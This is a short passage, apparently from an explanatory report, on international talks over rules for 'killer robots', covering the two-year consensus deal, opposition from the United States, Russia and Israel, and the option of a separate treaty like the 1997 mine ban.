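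The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement. It keeps the talks going, but because decisions require consensus, any member can still block a binding result.

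Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and Israel could stay out of it, as they did with the mine ban. If its drafters kept the expert group's definition, the treaty would also exclude most software that only recommends targets.
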